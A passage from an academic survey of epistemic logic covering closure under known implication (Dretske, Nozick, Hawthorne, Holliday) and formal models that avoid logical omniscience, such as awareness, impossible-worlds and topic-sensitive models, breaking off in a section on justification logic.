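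If the distribution axiom holds, and you know that the animals are zebras and that zebras are not disguised mules, then you also know that the animals are not disguised mules. A sceptic argues that you don't know they are not disguised mules, so you don't know they are zebras. A follower of G. E. Moore, who answered sceptics by insisting on ordinary knowledge, argues that you do know they are zebras, so you also know they are not disguised mules. Dretske pointed out that both arguments rely on the same principle, and he rejected it.

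Other attitudes clearly break the corresponding principle. In *The Case against Closure*, Dretske (2014) gives the example of Tom, who regrets drinking three martinis but does not regret drinking something, even though he knows that the first implies the second. Dretske argues that knowledge behaves similarly because knowing φ requires ruling out only the *relevant alternatives* to φ. On his account, you can know that an animal is a zebra without ruling out the far-fetched possibility that it is a disguised mule, but you must rule out that possibility to know that it is not a disguised mule.

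Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, reached a similar result by requiring beliefs to "track" the truth. An agent knows φ if φ is true, the agent believes it, and two further conditions hold:

- if φ were false, the agent would not believe it (*sensitivity*);
- if φ were true in slightly different circumstances, the agent would still believe it (*adherence*).

Your belief that you have hands is sensitive, because you would have noticed if you had lost them in an accident. Your belief that you are not a handless brain in a vat, fed artificial experiences, is not sensitive, because you would still believe it if you were one. Nozick therefore held that you know you have hands but do not know that you are not such a brain.

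### A model in which the axiom fails

Holliday gives formal versions of these theories. The following model simplifies one of his models, which concerns a medical diagnosis. Let z be "the animal is a zebra" and m be "the animal is a disguised mule".

| World | Animal | z | m | Relevance at a | Has the visitor ruled it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (actual) | zebra | true | false | highest | no |
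| b | antelope | false | false | lower | yes |
| c | disguised mule | false | true | lowest | no |

The truth clause for K is now:

Kφ is true at a if the visitor has ruled out the most relevant worlds where φ is false.

Kz is true because z is false at b and c, and the visitor has ruled out b, the more relevant of the two. K(z→¬m) is true because z→¬m is true everywhere. But K¬m is false because ¬m is false only at c, which the visitor has not ruled out. So the distribution axiom fails at a.

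The standard proof of the axiom assumes that the set of accessible worlds can depend on the world but not on the formula. Here it also depends on the formula, since the visitor must rule out b to know z and c to know ¬m. The proof would take an arbitrary world that the visitor has not ruled out, such as c, and rely on z being true there. But Kz no longer guarantees that z is true at c, because knowing z requires ruling out only b.

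Gail Stine objected that using different alternatives for the premises and the conclusion is equivocation. Mark Heller replied that the ordering of worlds stays the same throughout, as it does for counterfactuals. For example, "If I struck this match, it would light" can be true while "If I soaked this match and struck it, it would light" is false, because the nearest worlds where I strike the match are not worlds where I have soaked it.

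Holliday compares two ways of restoring a fixed set. The first requires the visitor to rule out every world where φ is false, even the far-fetched ones. This is the standard truth clause, and it makes Kz false, as the sceptic claims. The second, due to David Lewis, fixes a set of relevant worlds for each conversation. If that set is {a, b}, both Kz and K¬m are true. But K¬m would be true even if the visitor had observed nothing, since neither relevant world contains a disguised mule. Holliday calls this "vacuous knowledge".

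On Lewis's view, mentioning disguised mules can make that possibility relevant, and it is then no longer correct to say that the visitor knows the animal is a zebra. Dretske objected that saving the axiom this way makes it useless against a sceptic. If you try to infer that you are not being deceived, you raise the possibility of deception and can no longer correctly say that you know the premise.

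### How much else fails?

Monotonicity and agglomeration together yield the distribution axiom, so at least one of them must fail here. Agglomeration holds, so monotonicity fails. Suppose the agent knows φ and knows ψ, and let w be any of the most relevant worlds where φ∧ψ is false. Then φ or ψ is false at w, say φ. Every world where φ is false is also a world where φ∧ψ is false, so none is more relevant than w. That makes w one of the most relevant worlds where φ is false, and the agent has ruled it out because it knows φ.

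K obeys agglomeration but not monotonicity, the reverse of high probability. In the zoo model, K(z∧¬m) is true but K¬m is false, so the visitor knows a conjunction without knowing its second conjunct. Kz is also true, but K(z∨¬m) is false, because z∨¬m is false only at c. In 1970 Dretske thought it fairly obvious that anyone who knows "P and Q" knows Q, and he also held that anyone who knows P knows "P or Q".

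Holliday proves exactly how far the failures spread. If φ₁, …, φₙ and ψ contain no knowledge operators, then

(Kφ₁∧…∧Kφₙ)→Kψ

is valid on this theory only if φ₁, …, φₙ contradict each other, ψ is a tautology, or ψ is equivalent to the conjunction of some of φ₁, …, φₙ. The same result holds for his formal versions of Nozick's theory and of Ernest Sosa's *safety* theory, which requires that the agent would believe φ only if φ were true. An agent may therefore know p and know q without knowing p∨q, which nobody had set out to defend.

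The theorem also shows that these theories retain some principles useful to sceptics. For example, (Kp∧K(p→q))→K(p∧q) is valid, because p∧q is equivalent to p∧(p→q). A sceptic who can persuade us that we don't know p∧q can still conclude that we don't know p or don't know p→q. Holliday considers this principle about as dangerous as the distribution axiom, so rejecting the axiom on these grounds protects less against scepticism than Dretske and Nozick hoped.

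### The red barn

Saul Kripke showed that Nozick's account violates monotonicity even without a sceptical hypothesis. His example adapts one from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), in which Henry drives into a district full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. In Kripke's version, none of the fakes is red, and Henry happens to look at a real red barn.

If what Henry sees were not a red barn, it would not look like one, so Henry would not believe it was one. His belief that it is a red barn is therefore sensitive. But if it were not a barn, it would be a fake of another colour, and Henry would still believe it was a barn. On Nozick's account, Henry knows that it is a red barn but doesn't know that it is a barn.

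Nozick could reply with an amendment he had already made to sensitivity for a different case. A grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was well, so she would still believe it. Nozick therefore required only that she would not then believe it *by the same method*, which here is looking at him. If Henry infers "barn" from "red barn", his method depends on the barn's looking red, and a fake would not lead him to the belief by that method.

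Dretske defended his own theory in a similar way. On his account, Henry knows that it is a barn if the look of a *red* barn causes his belief that it is, but not if the colour plays no part in causing the belief.

Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, objects that the amended account saves the inference but wrongly implies that Henry knows both that he is looking at a barn and that it is a red barn. Henry has no idea that the red barns are all real. If, in Goldman's original district, he doesn't know that he is looking at a barn, he seems no better off here, and he doesn't know that it is a red barn either.

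### Hawthorne's argument from equivalence

Hawthorne (2014), in *The Case for Closure*, argues that Dretske cannot reject the distribution axiom without also rejecting one of two principles that are even harder to give up. The first is that an agent who knows φ also knows anything it can see a priori to be equivalent to φ. The second is that an agent who knows a conjunction knows each half. Hawthorne calls the second principle "Distribution", but it is a case of monotonicity, so *simplification* is a less confusing name. Hawthorne's example is a glass of wine, but the argument also works for the zebra.

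1. z↔(z∧¬m) (a priori, because no zebra is a mule)
2. Kz (by supposition)
3. K(z∧¬m) (1, 2, equivalence)
4. K¬m (3, simplification)

Alspector-Kelly gives a second argument for the same conclusion. If knowing φ is enough for knowing φ∨ψ, then K(z∨¬m) follows from Kz. And z∨¬m is equivalent to ¬m, because z implies ¬m.

Dretske has to accept equivalence. His theory requires *conclusive reasons*, which are reasons the agent would not have if φ were false, and equivalent propositions are false in the same circumstances. He must therefore reject both simplification and the step from φ to φ∨ψ. In his reply to Hawthorne, Dretske admitted that these are significant drawbacks but still preferred them to scepticism. Topic-sensitive logics block the argument at line 3 instead, because z∧¬m introduces a subject that z is not about.

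Hawthorne also shows that conclusive reasons fail to separate ordinary knowledge from the claims Dretske thinks we cannot know. Suppose you have a headache and believe "I have a headache and I am not a brain in a vat". If this were false, it would be because you had no headache, and you would then lack your reason for believing it. So you have a conclusive reason for the conjunction, although you have none for its second half. You can also lack a conclusive reason for an ordinary claim. Suppose you eat a small portion of salmon and know that you have eaten less than a pound. If eating 14 pounds would make you hallucinate having eaten very little, you lack a conclusive reason for believing that you have eaten less than 14 pounds.

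Another objection is that a visitor sounds absurd if they agree that the animal is a zebra and that zebras are not disguised mules, but will not agree that the animal is not a disguised mule. Dretske answered that remarks that sound absurd can be true. "The refrigerator is empty, but has lots of things in it" is true of a refrigerator that contains only air.

Alspector-Kelly supports Dretske's side with a more natural case. A couple reads on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While the wife buys coffee, the husband checks that the timetable has not changed. He can say that she knows when the train leaves, although she doesn't know that the timetable is still correct. The case weakens the argument from what people say, but it doesn't affect Hawthorne's derivation.

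### What the stripes are evidence for

Dretske was right that the animal's stripes are no evidence against its being a disguised mule. We can check this by assigning probabilities to the animal being a zebra, a disguised mule or an antelope, assuming that zebras and disguised mules always look like zebras and antelopes never do.

| Animal | Before looking | After seeing the stripes |
|---|---|---|
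| Zebra | 0.5 | 0.998 |
| Antelope | 0.499 | 0 |
| Disguised mule | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The probability that the animal is *not* a disguised mule falls slightly, from 0.999 to 0.998. Likewise, Hawthorne points out that a newspaper's report of a football result cannot be evidence that the result is not a misprint.

But it does not follow that the visitor fails to know ¬m. After the visitor has seen the stripes, ¬m is as probable as z, and it could never be less probable, because z implies it. Dretske replied that the improbability of m is not enough for the visitor to know ¬m, since you do not know that your lottery ticket will lose. Yet the remaining 0.002 probability of m is also the probability that z is false. If a risk of that size prevents the visitor from knowing ¬m, it is hard to see why it doesn't also prevent the visitor from knowing z.

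The evidence for ¬m can also come from another source. At a party, you can see that there is wine left in a bottle. Coloured water would look the same, but you tasted the wine earlier. Dretske used this example and accepted that it is compatible with the distribution axiom. His challenge was to say what other evidence there could be for the conclusion that there is a material world, or that the past is real. In the zebra case, our general knowledge of how zoos behave is an obvious candidate. The zebra is therefore a less convincing counterexample to the axiom than the brain in a vat, for which we have no such independent evidence.

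### Knowledge by competent deduction

A person may know φ and φ→ψ without having concluded ψ, so Hawthorne does not defend the distribution axiom as it stands. Following Timothy Williamson, he instead defends a principle about inference: **if an agent knows φ, competently deduces ψ from it and thereby comes to believe ψ, while still knowing φ, then the agent comes to know ψ.** The principle includes "while still knowing φ" because evidence against φ may turn up before the agent finishes the deduction.

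The distribution axiom describes what an agent knows at one moment, while Hawthorne's principle describes how an agent comes to know something by deduction. An agent who never infers anything satisfies the principle trivially, so the principle does not imply logical omniscience. But Dretske has to reject it as well as the axiom, because the visitor can deduce ¬m from z.

Hawthorne also states a version for any number of premises, which corresponds to the general rule in system K. The one-premise version corresponds only to monotonicity, so defending it is not enough to defend the distribution axiom.

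Alspector-Kelly objects to the principle because the agent might forget, during a long deduction, why ψ follows from φ and end up believing ψ out of wishful thinking. He prefers a principle about a single moment: if an agent knows φ and believes ψ *because* φ implies it, the agent knows ψ. Like the distribution axiom, this principle is static, but it covers only conclusions that the agent has drawn.

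### Many small risks

When a deduction has several premises, small risks can add up, as they do in the preface paradox. In Hawthorne's example, a businessman knows he will meet one person on Monday, another on Tuesday, and so on. But it seems outrageous to say he knows that *all* the meetings will take place, since somebody may fall ill.

Perfect reasoning does not solve the businessman's problem. It removes the risk of making a mistake in the deduction, but somebody may still fall ill. Williamson responds that knowledge involves no epistemic risk at all, so there is no risk to add up. Hawthorne notes that we must still explain why the businessman seems to know about each meeting individually but not about all of them together.

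This objection to the distribution axiom seems stronger than the zebra example. It needs no far-fetched hypothesis, and it doesn't challenge monotonicity, so Hawthorne's derivation of K¬m doesn't answer it. Someone who rejects agglomeration for this reason can still hold that agents know whatever follows from any single thing they know.

### Losing a premise

Drawing an inference can also make a reasoner lose the knowledge it started from. *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto 2019) describes Mary, who has checked her tax return very carefully and knows that it contains no mistake. In a separate frame of mind, she knows that her very reliable accountant has reported a mistake. She also knows that if the return contains no mistake, the report is wrong. The report is in fact wrong, and Mary could deduce this from two things she knows.

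But when she puts the two together, she reasonably starts to doubt her own checking. She suspends her belief that the return contains no mistake, so she no longer knows it. She has lost a premise instead of gaining a conclusion, without reasoning badly at any point.

Mary does not keep her knowledge of the premise, so her case is not a counterexample to Hawthorne's principle. It does count against the stronger claim that an agent can come to know whatever follows from its knowledge just by working it out. Van Benthem's dynamic version of the distribution axiom, discussed by both Holliday and Hawke and colleagues, replaces Kψ with "after a suitable inference, Kψ". Mary's case shows that this version can fail without a clause requiring the agent to keep its knowledge of the premises.

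Some philosophers would say that Mary never knew the return was correct, because she already had strong evidence against it. But if she did know it, a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would know less than she did. It would have considered the accountant's report together with its own checking, so it would have been in doubt from the start. It would not violate the distribution axiom, because it would know neither that the return was correct nor that the report was wrong. So we cannot work out what a perfect reasoner in Mary's position would know by taking what Mary knows and adding everything that follows from it.

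## What logic of knowledge is left when omniscience is removed?

Ordinary reasoners often fail to know something because they have not worked it out. The distribution axiom and the necessitation rule hold whenever we apply the standard truth clause for K to ordinary possible worlds, so to represent these reasoners we have to change either the clause or the kind of worlds it applies to. Removing omniscience is easy, but it is much harder to do so without also allowing an agent to know p∧q but not p.

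### Five alternative models

Suppose an agent has read the manual and sees that the alarm is on, but has not yet thought about the siren. Only w₁ is accessible from w₁, so the standard clause makes Kq true along with Kp and K(p→q). Under that clause the agent also knows every theorem, including r∨¬r, where r is "the neighbours are awake". We want Kp and K(p→q) to be true at w₁ while Kq and K(r∨¬r) are false.

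The bluntest method is to list the sentences the agent knows. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare this *syntactic* approach with three others. Each world w has a list of formulas, and

Kφ is true at w if φ is on w's list.

If the list of sentences at w₁ contains only p and p→q, then Kq and K(r∨¬r) are both false there. A list of sentences, unlike the lists of propositions in neighbourhood models, can contain p→q without the equivalent ¬q→¬p.

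The *awareness* models that Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced in 1988 keep the accessible worlds and add a condition. Each world w has a set A(w) of formulas that the agent is aware of, and

Kφ is true at w if φ is in A(w) and φ is true at every world accessible from w.

In our example, q is true at the only accessible world, but if A(w₁) contains only p and p→q, the agent does not explicitly know q. Dropping the requirement that a formula belong to A(w) gives the definition of implicit knowledge.

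A third approach, from 1994, replaces the set with an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a formula:

Kφ is true if the algorithm answers "Yes" to φ.

The algorithm is *sound* if it answers "Yes" only to formulas that are true at every accessible world, and "No" only to formulas that are false at some accessible world. A sound algorithm can answer "?" to any formula. One that only looks up stored sentences could answer "Yes" to p and p→q, but "?" to q and r∨¬r.

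Algorithms are useful for describing eavesdroppers, who can break any code in a possible-worlds model. In a standard description by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, an eavesdropper can split a compound message into its parts and decrypt a message if it has the key, but cannot break the encryption. The algorithm checks whether the eavesdropper has a message m by searching for a way to extract m from the intercepted messages and known keys using these steps. The search fails if the eavesdropper never obtains the key to m.

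The *impossible-worlds* approach, which Jaakko Hintikka and Veikko Rantala developed from 1975 onwards, keeps the standard clause but adds worlds where the laws of logic fail. Each impossible world has its own list of true formulas, which can be any set of formulas. Let u be an impossible world whose list contains only p and p→q. Let w₁ be a possible world where p and q are true, and suppose that only w₁ and u are accessible from w₁. Then Kp and K(p→q) are true at w₁, but Kq and K(r∨¬r) are false because q and r∨¬r are not on u's list. The formula r∨¬r is still valid, because validity in these models means truth at every *possible* world. The usual proof of the distribution axiom fails at u, where p and p→q are true but q is not.

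Finally, we can divide the agent's information into fragments:

Kφ is true if, in at least one fragment, φ is true at every world that the fragment leaves open.

The agent who never combined the manual with the panel has one fragment for each. It knows p→q in the first and p in the second, but q in neither. It still knows r∨¬r in both, because that formula is true at every possible world. As Hawke and colleagues point out, fragmentation alone preserves necessitation.

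### Awareness with distribution but without necessitation

It is odd to say that the agent is aware of p→q but not of q, since nobody can consider whether the siren sounds if the alarm is on without considering whether the siren sounds. We can rule this out by requiring A(w) to contain every part of each formula it contains. The distribution axiom then holds:

1. Suppose K(φ→ψ) and Kφ are true at w.
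2. φ→ψ and φ are true at every accessible world, so ψ is too.
3. φ→ψ is in A(w), so its part ψ is in A(w).
4. Therefore Kψ is true at w.

Necessitation still fails, because the agent may be unaware of r and so not know r∨¬r. Monotonicity fails too, since the agent can know p without knowing p∨r. Agglomeration also fails, because A(w) can contain p and q without containing p∧q.

But with this requirement, the agent at the panel knows q again. If it knew the first of a thousand atoms and knew that each implies the next, it would also know the last, so awareness of this kind represents an agent who lacks a concept rather than one who reasons slowly.

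In a common version, the agent is aware only of certain atoms and all the formulas built from them. Halpern and Pucella observe that the economists' standard models of unawareness work in essentially this way. The agent is still logically omniscient about formulas in its own vocabulary, and necessitation holds in a conditional form: if φ is a theorem and the agent is aware of all its atoms, the agent knows φ.

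Another problem is that, in this version, an agent can count as explicitly knowing a conclusion while unaware of a step needed to reach it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) describes two students whose geometry exam asks whether a certain angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned every theorem they need, so both implicitly know that it is. But one student does not have the theorem about exterior angles in mind, so she never reaches the intermediate result that this angle and another add up to 60 degrees. She is still aware of the statement "the angle is 30 degrees" because the question contains it, so by Fagin and Halpern's clause she explicitly knows the answer.

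In Kubono and Tojo's solution, an agent cannot distinguish two worlds that differ only in matters the agent is unaware of. Let s be the intermediate result and t the answer.

| World | s (the two angles add up to 60°) | t (the angle is 30°) |
|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | true | true |
| v | false | true |
| u | false | false |

The students' information separates w from the other two worlds but does not separate v from u. The second student is unaware of s, so she cannot distinguish w from v either. A chain therefore leads her from w to v and then to u, where t is false. Under the new clause, an agent knows φ if it is aware of φ's atoms and φ is true at every world that such chains reach, so the second student does not know t. The first student is aware of s, so no chain leads her out of w, and she knows t.

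The distribution axiom still holds under the new clause, because the worlds that the chains reach do not depend on the formula, and an agent who is aware of the atoms in φ→ψ is aware of those in ψ. Necessitation fails for any theorem containing an atom that the agent is unaware of. Kubono and Tojo explicitly set aside the case of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate. Schwarz described this kind of failure, which has nothing to do with vocabulary, as a lack of access.

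### What the unrestricted models have in common

If we impose no conditions on lists, awareness sets, algorithms or impossible worlds, the four approaches are equally flexible. Let F be any finite set of formulas, and let G be any consistent set of formulas without knowledge operators. Halpern and Pucella, building on earlier results by Heinrich Wansing and by Fagin and colleagues, show that each approach has a model with a world where every formula in G is true and the agent knows exactly the formulas in F.

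The proof needs just one possible world, w, where the atoms have whatever truth values make G true.

- With lists, let F be the list at w.
- With awareness, let F be the awareness set at w, and let no world be accessible. Every formula is then true at every accessible world, because there are none, and the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows.
- With an algorithm, let it answer "Yes" to exactly the formulas in F.
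- With impossible worlds, let the only accessible world be an impossible one whose list is F.

F could contain p∧q but not p, or both p and ¬p. It could also be empty, in which case the agent knows nothing. No principle about knowledge holds in all these cases. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only valid formulas are the tautologies, including those with knowledge operators, such as Kq∨¬Kq. The whole logic therefore consists of Taut and MP.

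To see why, take any formula that is not a tautology. If we treat each part of the form Kψ as an atom, some row of the truth table makes the formula false. Let F contain every ψ for which that row makes Kψ true, and let G record the row's values for the ordinary atoms. By the theorem, some world matches the row, so the formula is false there.

The row that falsifies the distribution axiom makes K(p→q) and Kp true and Kq false, so F contains p→q and p but not q. K(p∧q)→Kp fails when F contains only p∧q. Since only propositional logic remains, checking validity is only as hard as checking for tautologies, whereas in system K it is PSPACE-complete.

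### Requiring a possible world

The proof for awareness models depended on a strange kind of agent, one for whom no world is possible. Halpern and Pucella also consider what happens if at least one possible world must be accessible. They use simple models in which the same worlds are accessible from every world.

In awareness models, everything the agent knows must then be true together at some possible world. So the agent cannot know both p and ¬p. It also cannot know both p and K¬p, because ¬p would also have to be true at the accessible world. The new condition adds only these consistency requirements.

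Impossible-worlds models obey the same requirements and some others, such as KKφ→Kφ. If KKφ is true, then Kφ is true at some accessible possible world. Then φ is true at every accessible world, including the impossible ones, so the agent knows φ. In awareness models, KKφ→Kφ can fail because the agent may be aware of φ at the accessible world but not at the actual one.

If the actual world must be accessible, both approaches satisfy the truth axiom, but again the condition adds nothing else. Omniscience does not return, as the agent at the panel shows. At w₁ in the awareness and impossible-worlds models, the actual world is accessible and everything the agent knows is true, yet both K(p→q)→(Kp→Kq) and K(r∨¬r) are false. These conditions do not affect lists, because the truth clause for lists does not mention accessible worlds. They do not affect algorithms either, unless we separately require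 the algorithms to be sound.

### Adding probabilities

The approaches differ more sharply once the agent also assigns probabilities, because these must be assigned to at least one accessible world. Suppose someone thinks there is a one in three chance that 1591 is prime. Since 1591 is 37 times 43, it is not prime at any possible world, so a standard model gives "1591 is prime" a probability of 0.

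Adding awareness does not remove omniscience from the agent's probabilities. The awareness set limits what the agent knows, but the probability of a formula still comes from the possible worlds where it is true. All the usual laws of probability remain valid, so equivalent formulas always have the same probability.

With impossible worlds, we can give a probability of one third to a world where "1591 is prime" is true. But we lose most of the laws of probability for formulas. Although the probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1, the probabilities of φ and ¬φ can add up to more than 1 if both are true at an impossible world, or less than 1 if neither is. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only constraint left on a formula's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1.

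They also suggest how to choose the impossible worlds in a case like this. If we care whether each of k numbers is prime, we can begin with 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of answers, without specifying how multiplication works in them. Only one combination is really possible. A quick test might exclude the worlds where 3 is not prime, and further calculation would exclude more. This seems closer to ordinary uncertainty about arithmetic than an awareness model, in which the agent does not know that 1591 is composite even though it is composite at every world the agent considers possible.

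### Everything or nothing

Hawke and colleagues present the choice between these models as a dilemma. A logic of knowledge should support some inferences about what people know. For example, anyone who knows that Jones and Smith are both late must know that Jones is late. But the logic should not imply that people who know the axioms of arithmetic also know every theorem. Possible-worlds models do imply this, while unrestricted lists don't support even the inference about Jones.

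We could add the missing principles one at a time, for example by requiring any list that contains φ∧ψ to also contain φ. Hawke and colleagues object that such conditions restate the results we want without explaining them. This objection matters for a theory of what knowledge is, but it matters less to an engineer who wants to describe a particular program and can inspect its rules.

Bjerring calls an agent *moderately ideal* if it is logically competent but not omniscient. Such an agent may overlook a complex contradiction but never a simple one. To model one with impossible worlds, we would keep the worlds whose contradictions are hard to find and exclude the rest. But in *Impossible worlds and logical omniscience*, Bjerring (2013) proves that no framework of this kind can satisfy certain standard conditions. Attempts to model moderately ideal agents end up modelling either omniscient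 agents or extremely incompetent ones.

This can happen if every world is *complete*, meaning that for every formula φ, the world's list contains φ or ¬φ.

1. Let u be a complete impossible world. If its list contains some formula together with its negation, the contradiction is obvious.
2. Otherwise, the list must omit something that we can prove from formulas on it. Go through the proof and stop at the first line that is not on the list.
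3. That line is either a simple axiom or follows by one simple step from earlier lines, all of which are on the list.
4. Since u is complete, the negation of that line is on the list. So the list either denies a simple axiom or contains something like φ, φ→ψ and ¬ψ.
5. Either way, the contradiction is simple, and a competent agent excludes u.

The argument applies to every complete impossible world, even one whose contradiction seemed deeply hidden, so only possible worlds remain and the agent is omniscient again.

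Allowing incomplete worlds avoids this result. A list that contains p and p→q but neither q nor ¬q contains no contradiction. But if a world with that list is accessible, the agent can know p and p→q without knowing q, and so fail to take even the simplest step. We can exclude such worlds by requiring each list to contain the result of every simple step from formulas on it, but then each list also contains everything that follows by a chain of such steps, however long.

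Hawke and colleagues grant that Jago's models avoid both extremes by ranking impossibilities from blatant ones, such as 2+2=5, to subtle ones, such as the failure of Fermat's Last Theorem, but they want principles that hold for every knower, however competent. Bjerring and Skipper's *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* takes another approach, using a logic that represents reasoning as a process.

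### Knowledge and subject matter

Hawke and colleagues look for the missing structure in what sentences are about. In an example they take from Robert Stalnaker, William III of England may have known that England could avoid war with France. It follows that England could avoid nuclear war with France, but William had no concept of nuclear weapons, so he could not have known anything about nuclear war.

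On their theory, the content of a sentence has two components: the set of worlds where it is true, and its topic. "Not", "and" and "if" add nothing to the topic. So ¬φ has the same topic as φ, and the topic of φ∧ψ, φ∨ψ or φ→ψ combines the topics of φ and ψ. They also divide the agent's knowledge into fragments, each with its own topic. The clause is:

Kφ is true if, for at least one fragment, φ is true at every world that the fragment leaves open and φ's topic is part of the fragment's topic.

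| Principle | Does it hold? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| K(φ∧ψ)→Kφ | yes | φ follows from φ∧ψ and adds no new topic |
| Kφ↔K¬¬φ | yes | both formulas have the same worlds and the same topic |
| K(φ∧(φ→ψ))→Kψ | yes | one fragment contains everything needed |
| K(φ→ψ)→(Kφ→Kψ) | no | φ→ψ and φ may be in different fragments |
| (Kφ∧Kψ)→K(φ∧ψ) | no | φ and ψ may be in different fragments |
| Kφ→K(φ∨ψ) | no | ψ may add a new topic |
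| If φ is a theorem, so is Kφ | no | φ's topic may not be part of any fragment's topic |

On this account, the agent knows the parts of what it knows but does not automatically know every theorem. Within a single fragment, however, the distribution axiom holds and necessitation fails, just as in awareness models where the agent is aware of certain atoms. The main difference from those models is that topics belong to the meanings of sentences, so two differently worded sentences can share a topic.

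Hawke and colleagues discuss several awkward consequences, including that anyone who knows p also knows p with a thousand negation signs in front of it. They reply that a person who hesitates over the long sentence is ignorant about the sentence, not about what it expresses. The reply is reasonable in this case because the only difficulty is working out what the sentence means.

This theory is less convincing for arithmetic. "1591 is not prime" is true at every possible world, and it has the same topic as "1591 is prime or not prime". The theory therefore implies that anyone who knows the trivial disjunction also knows that 1591 is not prime. Hawke and colleagues accept that such results are implausible and consider adding mathematically impossible worlds, where 1591 is prime.

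That would not help with logical consequences of what the agent knows. Suppose ψ is a difficult theorem that follows from the axioms of arithmetic. On their theory, anyone who knows the conjunction of the axioms with ψ∨¬ψ also knows ψ. To block this with impossible worlds, we would need worlds where the axioms are true and ψ is false, which leads back towards worlds that need not obey any logical laws.

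They suggest instead that "she knows φ and ψ" often reports two pieces of knowledge in separate fragments. In a revised definition, knowing a conjunction requires only that the agent know each conjunct in some fragment, possibly a different one for each. Under this definition, agglomeration is valid for formulas without knowledge operators, and K(φ∧(φ→ψ))→Kψ is no longer valid.

But this works only if the axioms and ψ∨¬ψ are in separate fragments. If one fragment contains both, ψ is true at every world the fragment leaves open, the topic of ψ is included, and the agent knows ψ. Sudoku raises the same problem without advanced mathematics. The rules mention every digit in every cell, so the solution adds no new topic. Anyone who keeps the rules and the printed digits in one fragment therefore knows the solution. We could divide the clues among several fragments, but then we face Schwarz's objection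 that fragments are too crude to explain why a person can combine a few facts but not many.

### Does grasping a topic provide insight?

Rossi and Rosenkranz, in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, argue that the theory overstates how much grasping a topic can contribute to knowledge. Their example is the trefoil knot, a kind of knotted loop that is necessarily *chiral*, meaning that it cannot be deformed into its mirror image. Finding this out takes some topology, expert testimony or demanding mental rotation.

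Let t be "this is a trefoil knot" and c be "this is chiral". The theory allows someone to know t without knowing c, because they may not grasp the topic of chirality. Suppose instead that someone knows only the weaker claim t∨c.

1. t∨c is true at every world that the relevant fragment leaves open.
2. Every world where t is true is one where c is true, so c is true at all the open worlds.
3. The topic of c is part of the topic of t∨c.
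4. Therefore the person knows c.

So K(t∨c)→Kc holds although Kt→Kc can fail. Someone who knows that the loop is a trefoil knot may not know that it is chiral, but someone who knows only that it is a trefoil knot *or* chiral always knows that it is chiral. If someone doesn't know c because they are ignorant of topology, learning what "chiral" means should not be enough to remove that ignorance.

Greater logical skill would not justify the inference, because "trefoil knots are chiral" is not a truth of logic. Fragmentation does not block the inference, since every step takes place within one fragment. The reply about conjunctions does not apply either, because t∨c is a disjunction.

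The most promising reply is to add an impossible world where t is true and c is false. If the agent has not excluded that world, it can know t∨c without knowing c. Rossi and Rosenkranz accept that this works formally, but they ask how to decide which impossible worlds to include. We would need one for every necessary connection that an agent could miss despite grasping the topics. If we choose the worlds by asking what the agent seems unable to know, we build into the model the answers we wanted to derive from it. They conclude that, without a further condition, the theory describes agents who are experts on every subject they can think about.

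This seems right as a criticism of using topics alone. Topics explain why William III could not know anything about nuclear war, but not why someone who understands a question may be unable to answer it. Most of the ignorance that makes logical omniscience implausible is of this second kind.

### Ignorance instead of knowledge

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, apply topics to ignorance. They begin with three kinds that ordinary possible-worlds models can represent:

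- the agent is *ignorant whether* φ if φ is true at some accessible worlds and false at others;
- φ is an *unknown truth* if it is true at the actual world but false at some accessible world;
- the agent is *disbelievingly ignorant* of φ if φ is true at the actual world but false at every other accessible world.

They restate logical omniscience as the principle that an agent who is not ignorant of φ is not ignorant of anything that follows from φ. The principle fails for all three kinds, even without topics. For example, p∧¬p is false at every world, so no agent in these models is ignorant whether p∧¬p. But p∧¬p implies q, and an agent may well be ignorant whether q.

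The agent is no less omniscient for this failure, because in the same model it still knows everything that follows from what it knows. An agent can avoid being ignorant whether φ by knowing that φ is false, and the consequences of a falsehood may be true or false. A better test of omniscience is whether the agent can be ignorant of a valid formula. Without topics, it cannot be if ignorance means ignorance whether or an unknown truth. It can be if ignorance means disbelieving ignorance, but only because every truth trivially satisfies that definition when no other world is accessible.

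Kubyshkina and Petrolo then add topics, so that an agent who does not grasp φ's topic counts as ignorant whether φ. William III is therefore ignorant whether there will or will not be a nuclear war, although the disjunction is a tautology. Disbelieving ignorance, by contrast, requires the agent to grasp the topic, because nobody can be convinced that something is false without understanding it. With these changes, an agent can be ignorant of one valid formula but not of another.

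The problem of the trefoil knot also arises for ignorance whether. Since t∨c and c are true at the same possible worlds, anyone who is ignorant whether the loop is chiral is also ignorant whether it is either a trefoil knot or chiral.

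## Can a logic record the reasoning that the two principles take for granted?

When the agent at the alarm panel knows p and p→q, a possible-worlds model makes Kq true immediately. The formula Kq doesn't record the inference, so it is the same whether the agent needed one step or a billion. A logic can represent the reasoning by attaching a reason to each thing the agent knows, by describing what the agent knows after a step of thought, or by letting the agent's confidence in a theorem rise while it works.

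### Writing the reasons down

In *justification logic*, the formula t:φ means "t is a reason for φ". According to Bucheli, Ghari and Studer's *Temporal Justification Logic* (2017), Sergei Artemov developed the first such system, the Logic of Proofs, to explain intuitionistic logic in terms of classical proofs. Melvin Fitting later gave it epistemic models, so t:φ can also mean that the agent knows φ for the reason t.

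The variables x, y and so on stand for reasons that the logic does not analyse, such as an observation or a report. The constants c, d and so on stand for reasons to accept axioms. Two operations build longer terms from these, and they obey the following axioms:

- application: s:(φ→ψ) → (t:φ → (s·t):ψ)
- sum: s:φ → (s+t):φ, and t:φ → (s+t):φ

The application axiom is the distribution axiom with the agent's reasons written into the formula. Suppose x is the manual, which gives the rule p→q, and y is a look at the panel, which shows p. Then x:(p→q) and y:p are true, so (x·y):q is also true. The term x·y records that the agent applied the rule in the manual to what it saw on the panel.

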